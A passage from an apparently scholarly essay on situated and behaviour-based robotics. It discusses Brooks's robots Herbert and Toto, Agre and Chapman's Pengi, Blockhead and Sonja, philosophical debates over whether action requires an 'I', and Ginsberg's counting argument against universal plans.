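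The explore layer starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It blocks wandering so that the robot stays in place while it looks for a corridor of free space. Brooks meant the layer to use two cameras for this, but that module wasn't ready, so he used the sonars. The search produces the angle and distance of a target. The layer then sends headings towards the target, but the lower layers may alter them to get round obstacles. The explore layer therefore tracks the robot's actual path by adding up the movements measured at the wheels. It corrects the heading as needed and stops when the robot is close to the target.

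With only the avoid layer, Allen found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors. With the wander layer added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With all three layers, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room, going around anyone who stepped in front of it. It ran for several hours without hitting anything, though Brooks notes that the people around it took care to move slowly.

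Sometimes a sonar error put the target behind a wall. Allen then approached until the wall's push almost cancelled the target's pull, and stopped. None of its modules could detect that the target was out of reach. But the explore layer starts a new search whenever the robot is idle, so Allen soon headed somewhere else. To an observer, the robot would have seemed to give up and choose a better target.

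Allen's explore layer stores one kind of goal, the angle and distance of its current target. But nothing in the robot represents the purpose of going there, which is to explore.

### Herbert: collecting cans without a plan

Herbert was a more ambitious robot with an arm. Jon Connell, a member of Brooks's group, programmed it to wander into people's offices, take empty soda cans from their desks and bring them back to its starting point. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) lists its equipment, including 30 infrared sensors for nearby obstacles, simple sensors on the hand, and a laser system that measured depth up to about 12 feet ahead.

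Allen's modules exchange messages, but Herbert's behaviour-producing modules don't communicate at all. Each one receives sensor readings and sends commands to a network with fixed priorities, which decides whose command reaches the motors. No module keeps any information for longer than three seconds, so Herbert can't follow a stored plan or record that it is halfway through fetching a can. One module's action changes what another module senses:

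| What a module senses | What it does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A can-like shape in the laser image | Drives the robot until its arm faces the can | The wheels stop |
| The wheels have stopped | Starts moving the arm | The hand's sensors come near the can |
| The can is close to the hand | Moves the hand until there is a finger on either side | The can breaks an infrared beam between the fingers |
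| Something has broken the beam | Closes the hand | The hand holds the can |
| The hand has grasped something | Pulls the arm back | The robot can drive off with the can |

Herbert's arm starts moving when sensors on the wheels show that the robot has stopped, without any signal from the module that finds cans. If a person puts a can between Herbert's fingers, the hand closes and the arm pulls back as usual, even though none of the earlier steps has happened. A planner's executive would still be looking for a can, and would need some way to detect that it could skip ahead.

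Herbert gets home by what Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls a trick. Connell gave the robot navigation rules, such as turning left after going south through a door, and the distance between its fingers determines which rules apply. It follows its outward rules when its hand is empty and a different set, which takes it back, when it is holding a can. For example, after going south through a door and turning left, Herbert is heading east. On the way back it is heading west, so it has to turn right to go through the same door.

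Herbert's modules store nothing for more than three seconds, but the can keeps the fingers apart all the way home, so the hand works as a memory.

### Where is the goal?

None of Herbert's modules states the goal "collect cans". The can finder responds to a shape, the hand closes on anything between its fingers, and the navigation rules concern doors and compass directions. Connell chose these parts with the goal in mind, and together they achieve it in an office with cans on the desks. Collecting cans can be called an implicit goal, an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about although nothing inside the system states it.

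An engineer could still infer parts of the goal from Herbert's machinery. She could work out what Herbert picks up by examining the can finder, and that it returns to its starting point by studying the door rules. But she would also need to know about the building to see what the robot was for.

The same thing happened in two simpler robots, toy cars called Tom and Jerry. Each had four one-bit sensors and a control program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove the car towards moving objects, and another stopped it when something was too close in front. Together they made the car follow people and things at a short distance, although neither layer was designed to keep a distance while following.

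Brooks's robot Squirt moved in a spiral until its light sensor registered darkness, and then stopped. If it detected a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it moved towards the source of the noise and then looked for darkness again. As a result, Brooks says, it gravitated "towards the center of action". A person watching might have thought it was eavesdropping.

Brooks concluded from Herbert that observers easily credit a system with more internal structure than it has. Herbert seemed to be planning paths and building maps but did neither. But Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who built a robot called Flakey at SRI International, concluded from similar circuitry that an observer can legitimately describe a robot as having goals even if it doesn't manipulate symbols for them. Flakey's programmers wrote its goals in a high-level language, and software converted them into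 a network of logic gates. A reader can therefore find Flakey's goals in the program text but has to infer Herbert's from its design and behaviour.

Herbert's reliability at collecting cans is less certain. Brooks reports that it found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times, navigated for many hours and did all the tasks together in "one finale". He blames the hardware, whose chips worked loose in their sockets at least once every 15 minutes on average. Gat calls Herbert "very unreliable" in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) and says there is no record of it ever completing the whole task flawlessly.

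These accounts are compatible if something went slightly wrong in the finale. Either way, there is good evidence that Herbert could pick up cans, but very little that it could complete the whole task of collecting them. The architecture didn't cause the loose chips, but because of them we don't know how often the whole chain would have worked on sound hardware. Gat contrasts Herbert with Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989 that picked up styrofoam cups and took them to a light bulb. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing. Their higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much more ambitious, since it had to find cans with a laser vision system.

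### What Brooks rejected

Brooks summed up his approach in the slogan "The world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough can do without a copy. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks wrote that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems, which leaves room for it in the other parts. A later review, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes this claim. But many readers took him to be against representation of any kind, an impression encouraged by the 1991 paper's title.

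In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks calls the criticism that he allowed no representation "invalid". He accepts partial models of the world, each suited to a particular task, and says his robots can store information from one moment to the next. He rejects traditional AI's representation schemes, in which a central store holds symbols for individual things and a reasoning system manipulates them. He also rejects explicit representations of goals inside the machine.

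Some researchers were already putting a conventional planner on top of a reactive system, but Brooks thought this would only postpone the planner's limitations a little. He believed his own approach could eventually account for human intelligence too, and called this an empirical question.

Brooks's rejection of explicit goals is hard to reconcile with his robot Allen. The same paper describes Allen's top layer as selecting "a goal to head towards", and the 1986 design passes that goal between modules as an angle and a distance. His practice fits the narrower view that a robot doesn't need a central list of goals for a general-purpose reasoner to work on. He also accepted maps at first. In 1986, he called map making "of crucial importance" for a useful robot and made it the next level after exploring.

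### Insects and people

Brooks commented on drafts of Agre's thesis and served on his committee, and Agre describes the work of Brooks's group as by far the most similar to his own. He lists several principles the two groups shared. Their agents decide afresh at every moment what to do, rely on sensors more than on world models, and use the simplest machinery that will work. They also let the visible effects of one action trigger the next. Herbert's arm starts when the wheels stop, much as Pengi makes its second kick when the first has put a cube in line with the bee.

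Brooks credits Agre and Chapman with formalising these ideas as deictic representation. Their scheme fits his robots well. Herbert's hand responds to the-thing-between-my-fingers, regardless of which can it is or how it got there. Another of the group's robots followed moving objects using two unreliable visual processes, switching to the other when one failed. Brooks says it chased a black trash can on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Its program did not represent identifiable objects, so anything that moved could be the-thing-I-am-following.

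The two groups differed over perception. Agre and Chapman kept Pengi's general-purpose visual system separate from the circuit that chooses its moves. Brooks did not separate the two, so a single part of his network might sense, decide and act. He also designed all of a robot's perception around its way of life. According to Agre, even whether the robot has retinas depends on what it needs to detect.

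Agre attributes this to his and Brooks's different aims. He wanted to understand human beings, who can do many things with the same eyes, while Brooks wanted to build "highly specialized insect-like robots". A can detector is enough for a robot that only collects cans, but a person who collects cans also needs to see well enough to read, cook and cross the road.

Brooks also tested his ideas differently from Agre and Chapman. He insisted on physical robots because a researcher using a simulation could assume that perception would work. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he describes Agre and Chapman's programs as computational experiments in a make-believe domain. That description is fair to Pengi, whose vision was simulated. But Pengi won some of its games, while Herbert has at most one complete success on record.

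### Toto: the map returns

Around 1990, Maja Matarić, another member of Brooks's group, gave a map to Toto, a robot with twelve sonars and a compass. Toto's lower behaviours let it wander without collisions and follow walls and corridors. Other behaviours recognised kinds of landmark, such as a wall, a corridor or an area of clutter.

Toto's map consists of many identical behaviours, each a small network of modules. When Toto comes to a new landmark, an unused behaviour becomes the "place" for it and forms links with the places next to it. These behaviours also keep track of where Toto is, and the one for its current location becomes the most active. The same behaviours work out the route, whereas a conventional robot stores its map as data for a separate planner to use.

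A person sends Toto to a landmark by pressing a button on the robot. The behaviour for that landmark then sends a signal along its links, and the signal adds up the length of each route as it spreads. When the signal reaches the behaviour for Toto's present location, it provides a recommended direction.

Suppose Toto is at landmark A and the destination is D. The route through B is 4 metres plus 2, and the route through C is 3 metres plus 6. The signals arrive at A with totals of 6 and 9, so Toto heads for B. If somebody carries it to C instead and it recognises where it is, the signal there directs it straight to D, which is 6 metres away, rather than back through A and B, which is 9. Every place on the map continually receives its own directions, so Toto has no stored route to repair. If several destinations are active at once, Toto goes to the nearest.

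Herbert's task is built into its wiring and rules, but a user can send Toto to any landmark on its map, including one beyond the range of its sensors, so Toto needs an internal record of its destination. An engineer could find out where Toto was going by checking which behaviour the navigation signal came from, without waiting to see where it went. Brooks cites Toto as proof that systems like his can have goals, make plans and predict what will happen without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. This describes the machinery fairly, but Toto's map is still a world model, since the robot uses it to look up what its sensors can't reach and to predict which landmark comes next.

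The map also reintroduces something like names. Each landmark has its own behaviour, which represents that landmark wherever Toto is, much as BLOCK-A always refers to the same block. Toto combines this with a deictic representation, which Brooks calls the landmark-that-I'm-at-now. The behaviour that fills this role changes as the robot moves.

Toto therefore faces the difficulty that Agre illustrated with his boxes of corn flakes. When it reaches a corridor, it has to determine whether the corridor is new or already on its map. Matarić first added expectations about which landmark should come next, so that Toto could find its place again after getting lost. She then added a rough estimate of its position, calculated from its compass headings over time, which made similar landmarks much easier to tell apart. Herbert never had to tell corridors apart, but nobody could ask it to go to a particular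 one.

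## Who is the "I" in "the bee chasing me"?

Pengi has no representation of itself, although Agre and Chapman used "I" and "me" in their names for the things it deals with. This causes no problem in an ordinary game, because the board has only one penguin and the joystick moves it. Pengi never has to work out which creature it controls, and a bee near the penguin is always near that creature.

### Thoughts that leave out the thinker

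John Perry, whose work on indexicals Agre found close to his own, is best known for arguing that some thoughts can't do without "I". Teller retells Perry's 1979 example in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*. Perry notices a trail of sugar in a supermarket and searches for the shopper with the torn bag, who is Perry himself. He could learn that the man in the loud shirt, the man in the mirror, or even the man named Perry is making the mess, and still not look in his own trolley, because he might not realise that he is that man. Philosophers call the "I" in "I am making a mess" an essential indexical, because no name or description can replace it and still explain what he does next.

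In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry described thoughts that need no "I". He imagined the people of Z-land, who never travel, have no contact with anywhere else and have no name for where they live. When one of them says "It's raining", the others close their windows. The remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but no part of the sentence or of the speaker's thought stands for Z-land. Perry therefore calls Z-land an unarticulated constituent of both. The Z-landers can leave the place out because the rain they see and the windows they close are always in the same place. If they began telephoning people in the next valley, a listener who heard "It's raining" would no longer know whether to close a window.

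The same goes for persons. Someone who sees a cup within reach doesn't have to think about whose reach it is in, because the eyes that see the cup and the arm that reaches for it belong to the same body. The shopper does have to work out whose trolley is leaking, since the trail of sugar could have come from anybody's. Perry's two accounts therefore fit together. A thinker can leave himself out of a thought if he gets the information in a way that always yields information about himself, and otherwise he needs an "I".

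Like the person reaching for a cup, Pengi doesn't represent itself, but for a different reason. Its visual system sees the whole board from outside, and its joystick moves one penguin. Pengi's construction doesn't guarantee that this is the penguin it is watching, but the rules of Pengo do, because the game has only one penguin.

### The program, the penguin and the joystick

Agre knew that his use of "I" was loose. In the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking, he says, the "I" refers "metonymically" to the penguin. Metonymy is naming a thing by way of something connected with it, as when a driver says "I'm parked round the corner" and means the car. Agre's more accurate name for the cube is the-ice-cube-which-the-penguin-I-am-controlling-is-kicking. This still has an "I" in it, which now refers to whatever is doing the controlling. So there are at least three things that "I" might pick out:

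| Candidate | Does it have a place on the board? | Can a bee sting it? | What in Pengi keeps track of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program (visual system and circuit together) | No | No | Nothing |
| The penguin on the screen | Yes | Yes | Marker 0 |
| Whatever the joystick moves | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

A bee can't chase a program, so the "me" in "the bee chasing me" has to be either the penguin or whatever the joystick moves. Agre separates the program from the penguin when he answers a complaint about the game's violence by saying that "it is the penguin that dies, not the player". He had no reason to separate the penguin from whatever the joystick moves, because in Pengo they are always the same.

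Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, note that the pointer on a satellite navigation map might stand for itself, for the device or for the device's location. Drivers get home whichever it is, and nothing about how the device works settles the matter, so people can stipulate any answer or leave it open. Extending this line of thought to people, they argue that reasoning with "I" would work just as well if "I" referred to nothing, and that a robot that reasoned as humans do would believe "I exist" and be wrong. That conclusion depends on further arguments about why "I" can't refer to a body. The point about the pointer doesn't depend on them, and it holds for Pengi as long as the thing the joystick moves is always the penguin.

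### Two penguins on the board

They differ if the board has a second penguin that another player controls. The following case is derived from the simplified code in Agre's thesis, not from an experiment that he or Chapman reported.

Pengi normally places marker 0 only once, with `index-thing!` on the first tick. Agre defines this operator as moving the marker to some penguin, if one is visible, and it has no input that could specify whose penguin to mark. With two penguins, the marker may land on the wrong one. The test `marks-penguin?` would still return "yes", so the circuit never repeats the operation.

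Suppose this has happened, and the pieces are where they were in the earlier example of an attack, with the ice cube at column 4, row 5, and the bee at column 8, row 5. The other player's penguin starts at column 2, row 3, and that player happens to go after the same bee. Pengi's penguin starts far away, at column 10, row 1.

| Other player's penguin (marker 0) | Pengi's own penguin | Marked penguin in line with cube? | Marked penguin next to cube? | Pengi's command |
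|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (10, 1) | no | no | up |
| (2, 4) | (10, 2) | no | no | up |
| (2, 5) | (10, 3) | yes | no | right |
| (3, 5) | (11, 3) | yes | yes | kick |

These are the same four commands as in the ordinary attack, and they would be right if the joystick moved the marked penguin. But the joystick moves Pengi's own penguin, which goes up the far side of the board and kicks at whatever is next to it, if anything. If the other player had stood still, Pengi would have kept issuing "up" until its penguin ran into something.

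Pengi would defend itself just as badly. It uses marker 2 to look for moving objects near marker 0, so it would find the bees that threaten the other player. It would not notice a bee closing in on its own penguin unless the bee also came near the other one.

No part of the machine that Agre describes compares the joystick commands with what the marked penguin does, so Pengi can't detect the mistake. The mistake might still correct itself. If a bee killed the marked penguin and it vanished from the screen, `marks-penguin?` would presumably return "no", and the circuit would send marker 0 to the only penguin left. Pengi would then start playing properly.

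A designer could add a check in which Pengi orders a move and tests whether the marked penguin went that way. If it didn't, `index-thing!` would move the marker to the other penguin, since Agre defined the operator to choose a different object when the marker is already on one of the right type. A single test isn't enough, because the other penguin might go the same way by chance. If it moves at random in one of four directions on each tick, it matches one order with a probability of 1/4 and five in a row with a probability of (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A marker that had passed such a check would distinguish the penguin that Pengi moves from others it could have marked, and would be a very small self-model.

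An agent therefore needs an explicit representation of itself when more than one thing could be "I" and the right action depends on which one is. People in two valleys that always had the same weather could tell each other "It's raining" without naming a place, because the listener would do the same thing either way. A robot whose sensors are on its own body can work in a room full of identical robots without representing itself, because its bumper detects only what touches that robot. This is one advantage of an egocentric observation over the view of the whole board that Pengi gets. The robot loses this advantage as soon as it also has to use a map, a mirror or a message, because any of these may concern some other robot.

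### Putting "self" into a logic

Some researchers who used formal logic in their work on robots added symbols for the agent's point of view. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lespérance and Levesque (1990) wrote a logic with two special terms, *self* and *now*, and defined "here" as the position of *self*. They applied it to an imaginary robot, ROB, which moves one square at a time on a grid, turns, senses what is on its square, and picks things up.

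Logics of this kind usually represent an agent's knowledge as a list of the possible worlds consistent with it. Lespérance and Levesque instead list triples (w, a, t) of a world, an agent and a time. If (w′, a′, t′) is on ROB's list, then for all ROB knows, the world may be w′, ROB may be the agent a′ and the time may be t′. ROB knows something if it holds for every triple on the list. ROB can achieve a goal by doing an action if it knows which basic action that is and knows that doing it will achieve the goal.

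Suppose ROB is at square (3, 4) with an empty hand, and a block is there too. ROB knows that a block is at (3, 4), but for all it knows, its own position is either (3, 4) or (7, 1). ROB doesn't know that picking up will work, because it would achieve nothing in the alternatives where ROB is at (7, 1). By the definition, ROB therefore lacks the ability to get the block, although the block is right underneath it. If ROB instead knows only that a block is *here*, every alternative has a block under the robot, so ROB can pick it up without knowing anything about its own coordinates. Lespérance and Levesque prove a general version of each result. They also prove that ROB can get a block it knows is one square ahead by moving forward and then picking up.

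Another of their results is relevant to the two penguins. ROB might know that there is a block where ROB is and still be unable to pick it up, because the robot may not know that it is ROB. If the world also contains a robot called BOB, ROB's list can include both (w, ROB, t) and (w, BOB, t). The world is the same in both, so ROB could know every objective fact about the world without knowing which robot it is. Robert Moore's earlier theory of ability did not account for this, because it required only that the agent know, of the person who is in fact himself, that this person's action would achieve the goal.

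The logic also makes Perry's condition precise. With one penguin on the board, the same penguin fills the role of *self* in every alternative consistent with the screen. "The penguin is in danger" and "I am in danger" are then true in the same alternatives, so a machine that registers only the first loses no information. A second penguin adds alternatives in which one sentence is true and the other false.

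ROB can also connect the two ways of describing a position. If it knows that the only star-shaped object on the grid is at (3, 4), and senses a star underneath itself, it can infer that "here" is (3, 4). It can then use a map to get to other places. A purely deictic agent can't make this connection because it has no coordinates.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, the builders of Flakey, kept the logic but moved it from the robot to the designer's analysis. In their theory of situated automata, a component carries the information that p if p is true in every situation where the component could be in its present state, given how the machine is built and what its environment is like. For example, a wire that is on only when something is close to the robot carries the information that something is close to the robot. The machine needs no sentence saying so and no symbol for itself, since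 the words "the robot" occur only in the designer's description of what the wire means.

By this definition, Pengi's test for a bee near marker 0 ordinarily carries the information that a bee is near the penguin the joystick moves. If the board can have two penguins, the test can return "yes" when no bee is near that penguin, so it no longer carries this information, even though the wire and everything connected to it are unchanged. A designer can use situated automata theory to identify exactly which assumption about the environment has to hold, but the theory gives the machine no way to detect when that assumption fails.

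Agre considered the suggestion that ordinary logic could express deictic representation if it had a constant term "I". He answered that expressive power is overrated. "Simply positing a relationship between 'I' and the agent doesn't address the problem," he wrote, because the problem is to describe the causal process by which an agent keeps track of a thing. This is a fair complaint about ROB. The logic specifies what ROB has to know to pick up a block, but it treats sensing as an action that results in knowledge, without explaining how a sensor produces that knowledge. Yet the two-penguin case is awkward for Agre as well. Marker 0 has a causal relationship with a penguin and follows it around the board, but it is the wrong penguin, and the logicians can at least state what that means.

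*Now*, a paper on indexicals in AI, takes a position between the two. It agrees with Perry that rational action requires indexicality, but objects that almost all AI researchers have built it into the language in which an agent's beliefs are written. The paper instead places indexicality in the interaction between reasoning and acting. The check on marker 0 would work this way, since it ties the marker to the joystick by what happens when Pengi acts, without using any belief that contains an "I".

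### Does action require an "I"?

Ismael and Pollock ask what a designer would have to put into a robot that could do the range of things a human can in a complex and unpredictable world. They argue that it would need "I", "here" and "now". A program that plays chess by reasoning about its moves hardly needs these terms. It has to distinguish the present position from those that might follow, but it can do this with a present tense ("the position is B") and a record of the order of positions.

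A robot that reasons about how long things take needs more, because it has to represent times and pick out the present one among them. No description can do this, because one that fits the present moment won't fit the next, and the robot would need a new one at every instant. Ismael and Pollock hold that "I" becomes necessary in a similar way as the agent's reasoning grows more complex. They adapt another of Perry's cases, in which Rudolph Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a full biography of himself and pities the man in it. However detailed the biography was, Lingens could finish it without learning that he was its subject.

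Teller disputes that cases of this sort show anything about action in general. In his thought experiment, robots of different colours move around a grid with mirrors on all sides, so each can see every robot, including itself. A message board displays instructions such as "Red robot: move to B5". Each robot has to work out whether an instruction is meant for it, and Teller gives two ways to do this without an "I". In one, a robot compares the colour in the instruction with a colour stored in a special register. In the other, which needs no stored colour, the robot stamps its feet, looks in the mirrors for the robot that is stamping, and carries out the instruction if that robot has the right colour.

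The stamping routine also solves the supermarket problem. When the board announces that the red robot is trailing sugar, every robot checks its colour in the same way, and only the red one patches its bag. The routine can also replace a thought such as "that robot over there". When the red robot is told to go to the green robot's square, it finds from the mirrors that the green robot is at F11 and the stamping robot is at B5, and works out that it has to move six squares forward and four to the right. All the descriptions are in the third person, and the robot's wiring supplies whatever else is needed by connecting the module that orders the stamp to one particular pair of feet.

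Teller credits the philosopher Jenann Ismael, Pollock's co-author, with the idea behind this. In her book *The Situated Self*, unarticulated constituents and an agent's "architecture" together serve the function of indexicals. So her position isn't simply the opposite of his, since an agent can let its architecture handle much about itself and still need an "I" for harder kinds of reasoning. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* groups her with Perry because both rely on unarticulated constituents, and contrasts their view with one in which representations of oneself are a special kind of symbol in the language of thought.

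Bas van Fraassen objected to Teller that robots don't really act, any more than mousetraps do. Teller replies that this claim needs a separate argument, and that a robot can still act on behalf of its designer. A more practical weakness of his example is that the stamping routine identifies the right robot only if one robot stamps at a time. Teller stipulates that only one robot moves at a time, but every robot that reads an instruction must stamp to find out whether it is the one addressed. If red and green read the board together, each sees two robots stamping, and "the robot that is stamping its feet" fails as "the penguin" does on a board with two penguins. The robots could avoid this problem by taking turns or stamping in distinctive rhythms, but a third-person description can replace "I" only where something ensures that the description fits exactly one thing.

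*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) goes furthest in denying that a complete explanation of an action must include a first-person thought. Suppose that François believes somebody is about to shoot François, wants François to survive, and believes that François will survive if François ducks under the table. François ducks. Cappelen and Dever think these beliefs and this desire fully explain his action, without the further belief "I am François".

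The other people in the room may believe and want the same things as François, so Cappelen and Dever need to explain why only he ducks. In one model they offer, each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to action only when it matches something in the inventory. "François ducks" is in François's inventory and nobody else's. Cappelen and Dever don't maintain that people work like this, but the claim they oppose is about every possible action, so a single possible exception refutes it.

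Cappelen and Dever's strongest example is a robot called Robbie. Its programmers give it a map with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth. On this map it tracks books, tables and an object labelled R, which is Robbie. To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between R and the book, and moves its arms. Later the programmers add target maps, and Robbie acts to make the world match them. Robbie represents itself, but only as one object among many, and they write that "there's no sense in which he knows *which object he is*".

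A defender of the essential indexical can answer that Robbie's program treats R differently from every other label, since every route starts from R. If R were mistakenly attached to an identical robot across the room, Robbie's motors would carry out a route meant for that robot, just as Pengi steers one penguin by the position of another. Perhaps having this role is enough to make a representation first-person. Cappelen and Dever anticipate something like this reply, and say that if "first-person belief" means whatever sort of belief is enough for action, then it is trivially true that action requires one.

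They are right about a definition that broad, but R has a narrower role that an engineer could look for in a machine. The program uses the position of R to calculate every movement. Marker 0 plays a similar role in Pengi. Not every acting machine needs such a label, as an example from Cappelen and Dever shows. If Robbie's arms are fixed in place, Robbie needs only to track the objects around it and move an arm whenever one of them reaches a certain spot. It can do this without R because its programmers have relied on what Cappelen and Dever call "a certain stability in the world".

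José Luis Bermúdez has tried to defend the essential indexical with an argument that he thinks nobody had stated before, as Cappelen and Dever report in *Understanding 'I'*. One of its premises is that a person could have all of François's beliefs and desires and still not duck, if he believed that he wasn't François. This is plausible, but it shows only that a false belief about who one is can prevent an action, not that the action requires a true one. Pengi has no beliefs about which penguin it is, yet in an ordinary game it kicks the cube.

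According to a review of their book *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever also argue that Perry's supermarket case shows only that replacing an indexical with another expression can make a true explanation of action false. The same is true of ordinary names. Someone may cross the road to meet Mark Twain and not to meet Samuel Clemens, though they are the same man, and nobody concludes that action requires the name "Mark Twain". This weakens Perry's argument, but a designer faces the same problem with names as with "I". A robot that receives a message about "the red robot" has to connect that phrase with the motors it controls, whatever kind of expression it uses.

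The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Lespérance and Levesque (1995), in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*, say that the knowledge needed for action is "generally" indexical, and a robot with fixed arms or a helpful message board is not a counterexample to that. Cappelen and Dever deny only that it must be indexical. They have the better argument on this stronger claim, because Robbie with fixed arms could clearly be built. But this Robbie can do without R only while its arms stay where the programmers assumed. If somebody unbolts the robot and moves it a metre to the left, it will still reach whenever a book arrives at the old spot, and its map will not show the error.

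## What did leaving out the world model save, and what did it cost?

A program without a world model doesn't have to keep a description of its surroundings up to date or search through imagined futures. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that this advantage disappears for anything harder than a video game or walking about. If a program doesn't work out what to do while it is acting, its designer must store an answer in advance for every situation it could meet, and there are far too many to store.

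### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg mainly criticised the "universal plan", Marcel Schoppers's term for a table that lists an action for every possible situation. Ginsberg counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan, meaning one that gives the wrong action in some situations.

Suppose a robot has n sensors, each either on or off, and every combination of readings can occur, giving 2ⁿ situations. If the robot has only one action, a universal plan specifies whether to perform it in each situation, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans. Two sensors give 4 situations and 16 plans, while five give 32 situations and more than 4 billion plans.

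Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could carry out these plans. There are 16 kinds of gate with two inputs, and each input can come from any gate or sensor, as can the wire that triggers the action. A circuit of g gates can therefore take at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g+1) forms. To have a circuit for every plan, g must be large enough that

16^g (g + n)^(2g+1) ≥ 2^(2ⁿ)

This works out at about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Ginsberg added that settling for roughly the right action doesn't help, because even deciding whether to act needs a circuit of this size.

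Ginsberg illustrated the problem with nine lettered blocks that an agent has to stack to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but he assumed sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first to uncover another. Ginsberg thought Nilsson's success was "hardly surprising" given such sensors. He concluded that an agent generally has "to look, to think, and only then to leap".

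Besides pointing to the memory in Pengi's visual system, Chapman replied that Ginsberg's calculation applies to arbitrary plans, and useful plans aren't arbitrary. For example, an alarm that should sound whenever any of 20 smoke detectors is on has to give the right answer in about a million situations, but it needs only 19 gates. Chapman also pointed out that the same calculation would make vision impossible too.

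Ginsberg had anticipated part of this. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and he admitted that his hope for planners depended on the world behaving predictably. Chapman replied that a fixed circuit can exploit the same predictability. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out small circuits, but their advocates still have to show that one exists for each task, as Chapman did for the fruitcake problem.

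### Blockhead

Chapman wrote Blockhead in a day. It solves a harder version of the problem, in which it has to copy whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. His example has 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) ways. The circuit that chooses Blockhead's actions has 152 gates, and Chapman says it acts correctly in every arrangement.

Blockhead uses part of Pengi's visual system, with five markers:

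| Marker | What it is on |
|---|---|
| Model | The block that Blockhead is copying |
| Wanted | A block with the same letter, for the copy |
| Top | The top of the pile that the wanted block is in |
| Table | The table |
| Copy | The top of the new stack, or the table before there is one |

As in Pengi, the circuit moves the markers and receives simple facts about what is under them. In Blockhead, these facts include the letter on a block and whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can also move a marker by a set distance, such as the height of one block. Blockhead's only physical action is to put the block under one marker on top of whatever is under another.

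To find the stack it should copy, Blockhead puts the model marker on any block and moves it down until it is in the table, then up one. It then moves the marker right, from object to object, until nothing is further right. The marker is now at the bottom of the correct stack.

Suppose that this stack has an A on top of an E. A second E is at the bottom of another pile, with a K on it and a C on top. A second A is loose on the table. Blockhead proceeds like this:

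| What Blockhead does with its markers | What it does with the blocks |
|---|---|
| Puts the wanted marker on the second E, then moves the top marker up the pile to C | Puts C on the table |
| Moves the top marker up from E again, to K | Puts K on the table |
| Finds that the top and wanted markers are in the same place, so E is clear | Puts E on a free part of the table |
| Moves the model marker up to A, and finds the loose A with nothing on it | Puts A on E |
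| Moves the model marker up again, into empty space | Stops |

Blockhead never uses the letters on C and K. It doesn't represent how many blocks are on the E, what order they are in or where any of the unmarked blocks are. Ten blocks on top of the E could be in 3,628,800 different orders, and a program that described them with statements such as `(ON B0648 B1673)` would have a different description for each order. Blockhead's circuit registers only that two markers are in different places, and the right response is the same for all of them. Adding more blocks to the table doesn't give the circuit more cases to handle.

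Blockhead's circuit is small, but it takes longer to find the top of a tall pile because it has to move a marker up one block at a time. Nilsson's special sensor would have reported the top block immediately. Chapman's method is more convincing because most of its operations would be useful for other tasks. The exception is reading letters, and he says colours would work as well. But his method also brings him closer to Ginsberg's position, because Ginsberg objected to agents that do no computation while acting, and Blockhead does a small computation when it searches a pile for its top.

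Blockhead doesn't show that the markers themselves produce the saving. A conventional program could have the rule "if anything is on the wanted block, move the top block of that pile to the table", and it would ignore the same distinctions even if every block had a name. Vera and Simon remark that their ordinary symbolic program for the Tower of Hanoi works in much the same way.

The task is also forgiving. Every block is visible, nobody interferes, and putting an unwanted block on the table never makes things worse. Ginsberg's other example was chess, where moving one piece by a square can change which move is best, so a player can't safely ignore where most of the pieces are. A chess player can also use an extra hour to look further ahead, which Blockhead can't do. Ginsberg suggested that this ability to do better by thinking longer distinguishes cognitive behaviour from other behaviour.

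Chapman doesn't explain how the search for a second E avoids the E in the model, which looks the same. If Blockhead took that one, it would destroy the stack it was copying. It could check whether the wanted and model markers were in the same place, but this wouldn't rule out an E higher up in the model or one already in the copy.

### Sonja takes advice

Pengi and Blockhead do only what their circuits make them do, and nobody can ask them to do anything else. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes Sonja, a program that can take instructions. Sonja plays Amazon, a video game in which the player moves a warrior around a dungeon full of monsters. On its own it plays like a competent beginner. When there are several sensible things to do, it doesn't always choose well, and a person watching the game can advise it.

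In Chapman's example, the screen shows three magic amulets, one next to the warrior and two inside a room. The adviser tells Sonja, "Go in and get the amulet." The instruction contains no name or coordinates, so Sonja searches the screen for amulets and checks whether each is in a room. It rejects the nearest one because going into the room and coming back out for it wouldn't count as following the instruction. Of the other two, it chooses the one it rates as more likely to be what the adviser meant.

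When a ghost blocks the way, Sonja kills it with throwing stars, although the adviser hasn't mentioned it. Sonja then starts shooting at a demon in the doorway, and the adviser says, "Use a knife." A knife in this game can force a lock or kill a monster, so Sonja looks for a chance to do either. It finds no door to open and throws the knife at the demon. Throwing stars would also have worked, but killing a monster takes three of them and a couple of seconds. A knife is quicker, but Sonja can use each one only once.

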